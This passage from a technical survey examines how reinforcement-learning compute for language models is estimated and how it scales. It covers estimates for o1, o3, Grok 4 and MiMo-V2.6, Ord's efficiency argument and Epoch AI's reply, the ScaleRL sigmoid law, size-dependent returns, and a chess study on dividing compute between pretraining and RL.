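The company's statement comes from a passage about RL, but "training compute" could still include pretraining. A chart from the launch video, which plots AIME scores against compute for successive versions of o1 and o3, suggests that it doesn't. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that the earliest version had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25 per cent. A model with that little compute, including pretraining, would probably have solved almost nothing, so the horizontal axis probably shows RL compute alone.

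The absolute amount is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI looked for clues in DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. It cited an estimate that R1's RL took 2 trillion tokens and about 20 per cent as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek's later figures show that the estimate was far too high. Given the length limits DeepSeek set, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts can't have totalled more than about 210 billion tokens, and R1 took fewer GPU-hours than R1-Zero.

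A high score is weak evidence that a model had a lot of RL. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, but its RL took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for its original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01 per cent. Before RL, both models learned from reasoning generated by other companies' models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains". He added that companies were trying to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

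### One base for several models

According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI kept adding RL to the same base model, GPT-4o. Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI made o1 this way. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the same was true of o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they attributed 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training. These claims are analysts' estimates.

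Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, by OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This is consistent with a shared base, but it doesn't prove that o3 was built on GPT-4o, because two different bases could have the same loss. The models' capability scores were 127 and 149, respectively, which shows that capability can rise a good deal without better text prediction. Lorica attributes much of the rise to RL.

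OpenAI also had a larger base model available. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier that year. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

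Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because this would have needed more experiments, more RL tasks and more time than OpenAI had when Anthropic was ahead in coding.

Other companies were doing less post-training. Kourabi and Patel put it at about 5 per cent of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They think Google increased it for Gemini 3 but still did little compared with other laboratories.

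### Grok 4

xAI went furthest in its public statements. In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) said the company had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale". It had also made training six times as compute-efficient and extended its checkable tasks well beyond mathematics and code. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's figure of ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. The launch video included a bar chart of pretraining and RL compute, and Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads it as suggesting that the two were about equal for Grok 4.

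R&D World quotes Elon Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used 1 unit of compute for pretraining, and RL rose from 0.1 units to 1, total compute would have risen from 1.1 units to 2, which is less than double. Musk's second tenfold increase therefore probably refers to RL alone rather than to total training compute, unless xAI also expanded pretraining a great deal.

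"Pretraining scale" could mean FLOP or GPU-hours, and the difference matters because RL uses hardware less efficiently. If RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilisation, the same number of GPU-hours would give a third as many FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that the xAI statements behind the estimate are often vague. If half of those hours went to RL, Grok 4's RL took about 1,200 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's.

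### MiMo-V2.6 and other models of 2026

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, gave actual sums in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026):

| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Cost of RL | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| DeepSWE score before RL (%) | 58.4 | 48.7 |
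| DeepSWE score after RL (%) | 72.6 | 65.7 |

DeepSWE is a test of software engineering, and the scores are averages over three tries. Both models improved steadily as spending on RL rose.

Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 rollouts, compared with 512 per update for R1-Zero. The rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, or 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per update. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, fewer than twenty of these updates would use as many tokens as its entire run.

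For the Pro model, generating rollouts took 43.8 per cent of the RL cost, updating the weights 43.5 per cent, and grading 12.7 per cent. Grading was expensive because the grader ran tests and also compared the 16 attempts at each task, so that a clean solution could earn a higher reward than a clumsy one that passed the same tests.

DeepSeek's prices allow a rough estimate of the added-compute ratio for Xiaomi's models. By the $6N$ formula, pretraining took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for Flash. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, that is about $12 million and $7 million, so RL would be around 21 per cent of pretraining for Pro and 13 per cent for Flash. Xiaomi's actual pretraining costs may have been quite different, and the estimate omits midtraining. Even so, both shares are several times the 3.8 per cent for R1-Zero.

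Less detailed figures exist for some larger models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Assuming 20 per cent utilisation, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok 4 probably used more compute than most of those Claude models. Anthropic's figure is a total and doesn't show what share went to RL.

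xAI, now called SpaceXAI, seems to have put more effort into the earlier stages as well. SiliconANGLE reports that Grok 4.6, released in 2026, had a longer initial training run, partly on AI-generated data meant to improve its reasoning. SFT and RL followed.

### What a tenfold increase costs

RL compute could grow so quickly because it began as a tiny part of the total. If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes $r$, increasing RL tenfold multiplies total training compute by

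$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |
| 100 | 101 | 818% |

Raising RL compute from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute adds only 9 per cent to total compute. The next tenfold increase in RL nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. From then on, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose RL compute was roughly estimated above at 21 per cent of pretraining, a tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 2.6.

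This also limits how fast RL compute can grow. From o1 to o3, it grew tenfold in about four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expected growth to slow after that to about fourfold a year, the growth rate of total training compute. A tenfold increase would then take about 20 months.

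Ord estimates that by November 2025, RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million.

The arithmetic assumes a fixed base model and counts only compute, but training tasks also cost money. Kourabi and Patel report that copies of websites on which agents can practise cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that the large laboratories' data budgets will pass $10 billion in 2026, with good software engineering tasks selling for over $10,000 each. But developers can reuse tasks for later models, so this cost needn't rise in proportion to compute.

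### How much a rollout can teach

In the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord argues that each unit of RL compute teaches a model very little. If he is right, the rising cost of RL matters more.

In pretraining, picking the next token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. A trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's estimated storage capacity, 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its estimated 10¹³ training tokens and also gets 3 bits per token.

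In RL, as Thinking Machines also estimated, a rollout graded only pass or fail provides at most 1 bit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches 1 bit when $p$ is 50 per cent, and falls to 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. With 10,000 tokens per rollout, RL therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or one 30,000th of the figure for pretraining. With a million tokens, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for long software tasks, the fraction is one 3-millionth.

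Better grading can raise the limit, but probably not by much. MiMo-V2.6's grader compared rollouts with each other. A complete ranking of 16 rollouts contains at most $\log_2(16!)$, or about 44 bits, which is less than 3 bits per rollout. At about 130,000 tokens per rollout, the gap is still more than 100,000 times. A detailed numerical score could contain more information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

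These are upper limits on information, which isn't the same as usefulness. Ord acknowledges that much of what a model learns in pretraining is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas success at a task is nearly always relevant. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on AIME from at most 5.3 million bits. That is less surprising if RL mainly selects among abilities already learned in pretraining, because selection needs few bits. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million.

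The argument is stronger when a model must acquire a lot of new knowledge. Ord suspects that RL therefore improves the skills developers train for but brings fewer unexpected abilities than pretraining did. But according to Patel and Kourabi, o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, even though OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to.

### Reading an exchange rate off two charts

Ord's second argument compares the gains from RL compute with those from inference compute. OpenAI published two charts with o1, one showing its AIME score against RL compute and the other against the compute used to answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a hundredfold increase in compute. On the inference chart, the score rises from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. On the RL chart, it rises from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

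If a score rises by $s$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of $\Delta$ points requires multiplying compute by

$$10^{\Delta/s}$$

Going from 20 to 80 per cent by scaling inference takes $10^{60/30}$, or 100, times the compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half as steep, at 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the same gain through RL takes $10^{60/15}$, or 10,000, times the compute.

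The launch chart for o3 gives a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. But the result is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. Without Ord's rounding, the multiple is about 4,300 from the o1 chart and 7,400 from the o3 chart.

Ord also checks this ratio against later models. If RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute for the same gain, then ten times the RL compute should help about as much as three times the inference compute. On OpenAI's charts, o1 did need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar on tests of software engineering and science. This comparison is weaker evidence because Ord infers the tenfold increase in GPT-5's RL compute from the gap itself. Other improvements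 to the models could also have contributed.

For a company with many users, the early increases in RL were still well worth it. In Ord's example, using ten times as much RL compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining, and the company avoids tripling the tokens in every answer. This tradeoff becomes a problem when RL compute equals pretraining compute.

Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining, where the reasoning is shakier. Earlier estimates suggest that using 100 times more training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, helps about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. At Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match that, so tripling it would help only about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated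 that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Both figures rest on limited data, and Epoch AI's applies to the period when RL compute was still small.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute beyond GPT-5. In the November version, he allowed for ten or a hundred times more.

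### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, giving it more time to think is often more efficient than giving it more RL, and that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference.

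Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000 figure thin, because the slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The November version of Ord's paper partly addresses this with a copy of the o1 charts that shows relative compute, but not absolute amounts. The small number of points and the reliance on AIME for the RL slopes remain problems.

A more serious objection is that OpenAI's slope in 2024 needn't apply to later training methods. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If a better recipe doubled the slope of OpenAI's chart, the same 60-point gain would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times. But the experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3 did, so they don't show whether such an improvement would carry over to that scale. If the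 slope stayed at 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, xAI's sixfold gain in efficiency would add only about 13 points, as a one-time gain.

Epoch AI also responds to Ord's worry that users will keep paying for long reasoning every time they use a model. It argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, as chips improve and smaller models learn from larger ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year.

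Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained on larger models' outputs score especially well but tend to be more brittle on other tasks. Users whose tasks stay the same will pay less each year, but those who always want the most capable model may keep paying for long reasoning.

Ord's argument about rising training costs still holds despite the reply, because it depends only on the ratio of RL to pretraining. The charts also support the claim that o1 gained more from extra inference than from the same proportional increase in RL. The figure of 10,000 is best treated as a rough description of o1 and o3 on one mathematics contest, and the millionfold comparison with pretraining is too uncertain to support a forecast.

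Newer evidence also weakens Ord's conclusion that AI companies may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents OpenAI's measurements of its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026, and the models were still getting better at predicting text. Better base models may also make RL more productive, as in the OLMo 2 experiments, where later checkpoints gained far more from RL.

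## ScaleRL: 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how reinforcement learning scales on a fixed base

Ord's slopes came from a handful of points on OpenAI's charts. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, published far more detailed measurements. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how a model's score rises with RL compute when the base model and training problems are fixed. With a stable recipe, the score followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and the first half of a run was enough to forecast the rest.

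### The experiment

Most runs trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The team ran SFT on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning before RL, so RL didn't start directly from a base model.

The training problems came from Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team held out 1,000 of them at random. Every 100 updates, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the average share of correct answers.

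A standard run used 80 GPUs, with 64 generating rollouts and 16 updating the weights. If the model's reasoning ran too long, the program inserted a sentence telling it that time was up and it should answer. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero, but on newer, faster chips.

### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the pass rates:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

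- $C$ is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours.
- $R_C$ is the pass rate on the held-out problems at that point.
- $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

For the longest run, the fitted values are $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. The team doesn't give $R_0$, so the last column below assumes the model started at 30 per cent. The middle column doesn't depend on that assumption.

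| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain (%) | Predicted pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 31.8 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 46.0 |
| 50,000 | 93 | 62.1 |
| 250,000 | 99.5 | 64.3 |

The first 2,000 GPU-hours add less than 2 points. A fivefold increase to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 14 points, and another to 50,000 adds 16, but a third, to 250,000, would add only about 2.

The slow start is the least reliable part of the curve. In most runs the score rose quickly during the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass over the problems, and the team left those hours out of its fits.

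### Forecasting the rest of a run

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. In many smaller runs, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours also closely predicted the results up to 16,000.

These tests are easier than they sound. According to the fitted values, the 8-billion-parameter model had already made 93 per cent of its gain when the forecast began, and 98 per cent by the end of the run. Scout went from 90 to 98 per cent. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore depended mostly on estimating the level at which the score would settle.

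A power law, another plausible curve, did not give a stable ceiling when the team fitted it to the same data. Its estimate was 100 per cent, but fell to 74 per cent when they left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5 per cent both times. Shen and colleagues argue that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until the curve has begun to flatten, although forecasts from much earlier in a run would be more useful.

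RL runs also vary by chance. Three repeats of the same recipe had ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another, so the team treats differences of less than 2 points as noise.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Number precision had one of the largest effects. The program that generates rollouts and the program that updates the weights round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. RL methods use the ratio of these probabilities to decide how strongly to learn from each token, and small rounding errors distort that ratio. Switching the network's last layer to 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

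The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, also affected the ceiling. GRPO and a common variant called DAPO stop learning from a token once its ratio passes a limit. A newer method, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps learning from the token, and its ceiling was much higher. DAPO's ceiling also changed with the choice of limit.

Other choices mainly affected speed. In an older set-up, the GPUs alternate between generating a batch of rollouts and training on it. PipelineRL generates rollouts continuously and loads new weights even in the middle of a rollout. It reached about the same ceiling with much less compute because the GPUs spent less time idle. The method of averaging the loss also had little effect on the ceiling.

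Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. Its ceiling of 61 per cent was higher than those of the four recipes they reproduced, which were DAPO and the recipes of DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more rollouts reached the length limit.

Larger batches and longer rollouts then raised ScaleRL's ceiling further, but slowed its progress:

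| ScaleRL run | Ceiling $A$ (%) | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard (768 rollouts per update) | 61.0 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8B, 2,048 rollouts per update | 64.5 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 8B, rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Scout | 71.0 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

A developer who judged by short runs would therefore choose the wrong batch size. If both 8B runs start at 30 per cent, the fitted curves put the standard batch at 59 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours and the larger batch at 46 per cent. The larger batch overtakes at about 38,000 GPU-hours. It would overtake at roughly 45,000 if both runs started at 20 per cent, or 30,000 if they started at 40 per cent. In a talk at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Khatri and colleagues warned that longer training can't fix a recipe whose performance levels off at a low score.

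However, it's hard to say which choices set the ceiling, because their effects depend on the rest of the recipe. The team reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Their ceilings were all within 2 points of one another, including those of the version without the precision fix and the one that went back to DAPO's loss. The precision fix had added 9 points to a weaker recipe but made almost no difference to this one, although it still helped with Scout. The team kept choices that barely changed the ceiling partly because they make training more stable.

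### A larger base model

Scout's ceiling was 6.5 points above the smaller model's best result, and Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. No recipe change in the table produced as large an improvement.

The one-sixth figure counts only RL compute and leaves out the compute needed to pretrain a larger model. *How to scale RL* (2025), an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that the study doesn't show how to choose a base model when total compute matters. Two models are also too few to separate the effect of size from that of better pretraining.

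### Why a pass rate has to flatten

Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same proportion. Unlike loss, a pass rate has a maximum of 100 per cent, so its gains must eventually shrink even if the model keeps learning at a steady pace.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute doubles a model's odds of solving a problem. If it starts at even odds, its chance of success goes from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89 and 94. The odds grow just as fast at each step, but the gain in percentage points falls from 17 to 5. The sigmoid law has the same form. If $f$ is the share of the total gain made so far, the formula rearranges to

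$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

With $B = 1.70$, ten times the compute multiplies these odds by 50.

This explains why a curve would flatten near 100 per cent, but the longest run flattened at 64.5, so the model must have been making little or no progress on some problems. It may have failed some of them on every try, so that similar training problems gave it nothing to learn from. Others may have needed longer solutions than the limit allowed, which would fit the higher ceiling for 32,000-token rollouts. With much more compute, the model might eventually solve some of these problems and start a second rise, which a curve with a single ceiling can't predict.

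Developers use pretraining scaling laws to choose a model's size and the amount of data before an expensive run, as Interconnects explains. The RL curves are mainly useful for comparing recipes on an existing base model.

### Returns across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at how the base model's size changes the returns to RL. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 others. They found that a power law fitted the failure rate $L$, which is one minus the pass rate:

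$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $C$ is RL compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $E(N)$ sets the starting level for each size. The exponent $k(N)$ measures how fast failures decline. It rises with model size towards a limit, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half of that limit at size $N_0$. One of the fits for the base models gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion, which implies:

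| Parameters | $k(N)$ | Fall in failures per tenfold increase in compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10 |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20 |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23 |

At these rates, the largest model would need about 430 times as much RL compute to halve its failures, and the 7-billion-parameter model about 2.5 million times as much.

The benefit of size shrinks after 32 billion parameters, and under this formula failures would fall by only 27 per cent per tenfold increase even for an infinitely large model. The evidence for that limit is thin, because only one Qwen model had more than 32 billion parameters and the formula has a limit built in, whatever the data. Estimates of the limit, $K_{\max}$, range from 0.128 to 0.163 for Qwen, depending on the fit. The same formula fits Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters well, but with a smaller $K_{\max}$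 of 0.074 to 0.091.

Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute, because a smaller model can make more updates.

Taken literally, this power law implies that every model eventually solves every problem, which conflicts with a ceiling of 64.5 per cent. Tan and colleagues say the steady decline is characteristic of the period of rapid improvement, so it probably corresponds to the steep middle of a sigmoid. In an appendix, they also fit an S-shaped curve with a minimum failure rate that depends on model size. In that fit, RL could raise the pass rate by at most 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 33 for the 32-billion one and 31 for the 72-billion one.

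### Training on the same problems again

Good RL problems are scarce, so models often need to train on the same ones repeatedly. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and varied the number of different problems. Repeating a smaller set up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance on new problems, but repeating an even smaller set 100 times caused clear overfitting. Repetition probably does less harm in RL than in supervised training because the model writes new solutions on every pass.

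ScaleRL's longest run was within this range on average. At 16 rollouts per problem, its 7,400 updates add up to about 18 passes over the training set. Harder problems came up more often, because the recipe permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time. The run by Yue and colleagues made more passes over far fewer problems, and afterwards the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones.

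The safe number of repeats also depends on the number of problems and of rollouts per problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a budget of rollouts:

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

$B_p$ is the number of problems in each update, $n$ is the number of rollouts per problem, and $M$ is the number of updates. As the budget grew, the best value of $n$ rose and then levelled off. With 6,000 problems, the model kept benefiting up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, the best value was 256, and at 512 the model overfitted.

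In *IsoCompute Playbook*, extra rollouts made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it find a first correct solution on hard ones. But very large groups were a poor use of compute on the hard set, because much of that compute went to problems the model never solved. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed, whereas *IsoCompute Playbook* went up to 2,048.

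### Other subjects and longer tasks

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sigmoid holds outside the original set-up. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in two runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some programming. They fitted the first 200 updates with both a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute.

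The straight line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened, following the sigmoid. Both forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that, if RL works by making successful strategies more likely, either curve can approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good sigmoid fit over a short run is therefore weak evidence that performance has a ceiling.

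A forecast for one kind of problem may not hold for another. In the runs by Tan and colleagues, training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely changed programming and science scores, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Even within mathematics, Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests such as AIME while their scores on the held-out Polaris problems were still rising. However, in one run that they trained on mathematics and programming together, the sigmoid predicted both scores well.

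The nearest evidence for agents on long tasks comes from how their scores rise as they work. *EdgeBench* (2026) finds that S-shaped curves fit this progress well and that a curve with no ceiling fits far worse. Several S-shaped curves fit about equally well, so its researchers chose the sigmoid for theoretical reasons. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves and found that agents with similar early scores can later improve by very different amounts. Both studies measure time spent on a task, and neither tests how performance grows with RL training compute.

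*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) did use RL, training models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to plan trips. Larger models did better with every type of reward, by varying amounts. With one type, moving from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points. This supports the finding that the base model matters, but three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

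*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that there are no scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. It reports that in the game Craftax, the best performance for a given amount of compute didn't follow a single straight line on logarithmic axes throughout training. Meanwhile, Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL system for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to keep scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute for thousands of updates.

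Such a long rise is compatible with ScaleRL's results because each ceiling is specific to a recipe, base model and set of problems. Interconnects notes that 8-billion-parameter models can already learn to solve most Polaris-style problems from a simple SFT set, and expects stronger base models to need harder problems. A developer who keeps adding harder problems changes a condition that is fixed in the sigmoid law, so a ceiling measured on the old problems no longer applies.

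## A chess study of how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fixed the base model and varied the RL. A developer planning a new model also has to decide how much of the budget to spend on the base model. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published a formula, based on small models that play chess, that predicts a model's score from its pretraining and RL. In their experiments, it was best to spend most of the compute on pretraining, but the best share for RL rose with the total budget.

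### Three stages of training in chess

Pretraining a large language model dozens of times would cost too much, and web text is so varied that it's hard to tell which abilities came from it. Chess avoids both problems because small models can learn to play reasonably well and researchers can control which games a model has seen. A program can also check every move. The study's largest pretraining runs used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the compute used to train the base model of Olmo 3 32B.

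Every model started from random weights and went through three stages:

1. **Pretraining on human games.** The models learned to predict the next token in records of fast games played on the website Lichess in 2022. The full collection has 54 billion tokens, and the players range from weak amateurs to the very strongest.
2. **SFT on reasoning traces.** The models trained on 33,000 chess puzzles with worked solutions. The reasoning consists entirely of chess moves, with no words. It lists several ways the game might continue and then commits to one.
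3. **RL on puzzles.** The models attempted 62,300 puzzles, with eight rollouts per puzzle in each GRPO update. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

The puzzles came in five levels of difficulty, and another 1,480 puzzles served as the test. To prevent leaks, the team deleted any pretraining game that included a puzzle position.

The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens. They took checkpoints from four of those sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and ran SFT and RL from each, for 36 combinations in all. The larger models generally had shorter RL runs. The team's released checkpoint collection, Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models*, lists runs of 2,000 to 5,000 updates for the smallest of the four sizes and 500 to 2,000 for the largest.

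Two details of the SFT stage make comparisons between model sizes less reliable than comparisons between checkpoints of the same size. A single 200-million-parameter model wrote the reasoning traces for all the models, so the smaller ones learned from a stronger player. The team also found that a setting meant to help the models handle long sequences had been left off, and that turning it on improved the results after SFT, especially for smaller models.

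### The joint law

Shen and colleagues describe the score after RL with this formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

- $R$ is the predicted pass@1 on puzzles from the third and fourth levels of difficulty.
- $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the RL compute in FLOP, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference budget of 10²⁰ FLOP.
- $L$ is the base model's pretraining loss on human games it hasn't seen.
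- $f(L)$ is the score after the reference amount of RL.
- $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, for a model with $N$ parameters pretrained on $T$ tokens.

Pretraining therefore helps twice. A lower loss raises the score at any given RL budget, and a model that has seen more games also improves faster during RL. The fitted functions are

$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}, \qquad g(N,T) = a + b\log_{10}T + c\log_{10}N$$

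The team fitted $g$ four times, leaving out one model size each time, and got values of 0.016 to 0.019 for $b$ and 0.004 to 0.014 for $c$. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens therefore adds about 1.7 percentage points to a model's gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and having ten times as many parameters adds 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Take a base model with a loss of 0.50. After 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, its predicted score is

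$$0.0314 + 129.85 \times e^{-12.85 \times 0.50} \approx 0.242$$

or 24.2 per cent. The team also fitted $f$ at smaller reference budgets, and those versions fill in the rest of this table. The last column is the average gain per tenfold increase between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

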